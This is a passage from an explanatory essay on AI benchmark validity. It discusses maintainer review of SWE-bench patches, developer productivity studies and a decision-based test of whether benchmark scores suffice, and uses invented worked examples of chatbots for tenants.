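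When the team ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, hostility fell, but users might have seen more views they already agreed with. So considered preferences are also an imperfect standard. An easy improvement for the housing company would be to ask tenants about the letter again after a month, when they know how the landlord responded.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Outcomes allow a direct check of predictive validity. To solve a real software problem, a model has to write code that passes tests and that the project's maintainers want. People often read a SWE-bench score as the share of such problems that a model can solve. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches written by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each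 patch.

They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR took this as a measure of how inconsistent such decisions are, and divided every acceptance rate by 68 percent. A model whose patches were accepted for 34 percent of the tasks would therefore get 34/68, or 50 percent.

On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem.

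The test scores could also overstate progress. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted its work hardly more often. METR also found that acceptance improved more slowly than test scores, though it considers this weak evidence because the difference largely disappeared when it included only the leading models.

The maintainers made hypothetical decisions about old problems, without the automated checks they normally use. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. All five models are now old, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR concludes that people shouldn't read the score as a measure of usefulness, but it doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code.

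Newer results on code quality are very different. In the public benchmark by Lu and colleagues, a language model graded the quality of each patch and rejected only 2.1 percent of those that had passed the tests. Today's agents may write much tidier code, or the language model may be more lenient than a maintainer who will have to work with the code later. Having maintainers review a sample of the same patches would show which explanation is right.

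Cursor compares its benchmark with live use instead. Jain says CursorBench's rankings of models agree more closely with the company's measures of developers' experience than public benchmarks' rankings do. This is the right kind of check, but those measures combine several signals from how people interact with the product, and Jain doesn't give the correlation. In one live experiment, the company removed a search tool from its agent and found that the tool mattered most for questions about large codebases. The company could attribute the change to the tool because nothing else differed.

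### From code to software that people use

Accepted code is only a step towards software that someone uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three generations of AI tools. The first suggested code as they typed, the second worked alongside them as an agent, and the third carried out tasks alone. To estimate the effect, the researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

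The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three.

| Activity | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes offered for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 percent, while releases rose by only 30 percent. The number of new apps also grew in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them.

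Demirer and colleagues think that human work holds up the later stages, because someone still has to review the code and prepare the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If X is the amount of code, H is the human effort at the next stage and both have equal weight, this gives

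output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If X and H both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent unless people also did more reviewing. The equal weights are invented, but the example shows how a large improvement at one stage can produce a much smaller one in the final output.

A coding benchmark tests the early stages, so a high score could correctly predict more code but poorly predict how much software reaches users. The study didn't compare benchmark scores, so it can't show how well any particular benchmark predicts releases. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, and may have done so because they had a busy project ahead. The researchers checked for this by examining activity before adoption and running the same analysis on tools without AI.

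Outcomes can also be too distant to show whether a model did what someone asked. A developer who asks for a function and gets a good one is satisfied, even if the company never releases the app. A landlord may ignore an excellent letter requesting a repair because he can't afford a new boiler. Scoring a chatbot by whether the repair happens therefore requires a way to separate the letter's effect from other causes.

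### When a score is enough for a decision

A buyer needs a benchmark to provide enough information for the decision at hand, not to predict everything about a model. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, turn this into a test. They group all candidates with the same benchmark results and check whether the same decision is right for everyone in the group. If the right decision differs within a group, the benchmark results aren't enough to decide on.

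In symbols, E(s) is the evidence about candidate s, and D(s) is the right action. The benchmark is complete for that action if some rule φ gives D(s) = φ(E(s)) for every candidate. Here is an invented example with six chatbots for tenants.

| Chatbot | Benchmark score | Keeps the dates | Suitable for tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 90 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 80 | No | No |
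| E | 70 | No | No |
| F | 70 | No | No |

The score is enough to determine the decision in four of the six cases. C and D need different decisions but have the same score, so no recalculation of that score can distinguish them. Checking whether each chatbot keeps the dates is enough to determine the decision in all six cases.

Mansouri and Arai tried this on existing data, mostly from chemistry and materials science. In one case, they used a material's formation energy as the benchmark for a decision about its band gap, a different property that affects how it conducts electricity. Decisions based on the benchmark alone were wrong for 20.3 percent of materials. They then decided immediately only when all similar materials in their reference data pointed to the same decision, and measured the band gap of the rest. Errors fell to 0.128 percent, but they had to measure more than 97 percent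 of the materials.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs. The extra measurements pay for themselves if one costs less than

errors avoided / number of extra measurements

as a fraction of the cost of a wrong decision. For the materials, this came to 20.7 percent.

A second example shows why the strict version of the test can alarm people unnecessarily. Mansouri and Arai used seven toxicity tests as the evidence and an eighth as the decision. They report that 97.9 percent of the evidence was mixed, meaning that compounds with the same seven results differed on the eighth. Yet following the majority in each group gave the wrong answer for only 1.19 percent of compounds, because a single exception is enough to make a large group mixed. Extra measurements were worth making only if each cost less than 1.18 percent of the cost of a mistake. A buyer should therefore look at how often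 the benchmark leads to a wrong decision and what that costs, not just whether exceptions exist.

Nobody has yet shown that this works for chatbots. Mansouri and Arai could look up the right decision in existing data, but the housing company would have to find out which chatbots suit its tenants before it could test whether a score was enough.

### What each kind of record can support

The three uses of behaviour improve different kinds of validity, and each has a cost.

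| Use | What improves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Requests as items | Ecological validity, because the topics and wording are real | Filters and users' expectations leave out needs, which weakens content validity, and there may be no fair answer key |
| Reactions as scores | Users judge whether an answer satisfies them | Style and flattery add construct-irrelevant variance, and people vote before they know the consequences |
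| Outcomes as a check | Testers can measure predictive validity | Other causes affect the result, and good data arrive slowly |

Random assignment keeps the other causes from systematically favouring one chatbot. The housing company could assign each tenant one of two chatbots at random and record how many got a repair booked within a fortnight. If 50 percent of tenants succeed with one chatbot and 55 percent with the other, the company would need about 1,560 tenants per chatbot to detect the difference, according to the formula used earlier for simulated users.

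The company would then know which of the two chatbots to use, but very little about whether a benchmark predicts repairs. A benchmark has an even chance of ranking two chatbots correctly by luck. The chance of ranking five correctly by luck is 1 in 120, but the trial would need about 7,800 tenants, and more if some of the chatbots were closer than five points apart.
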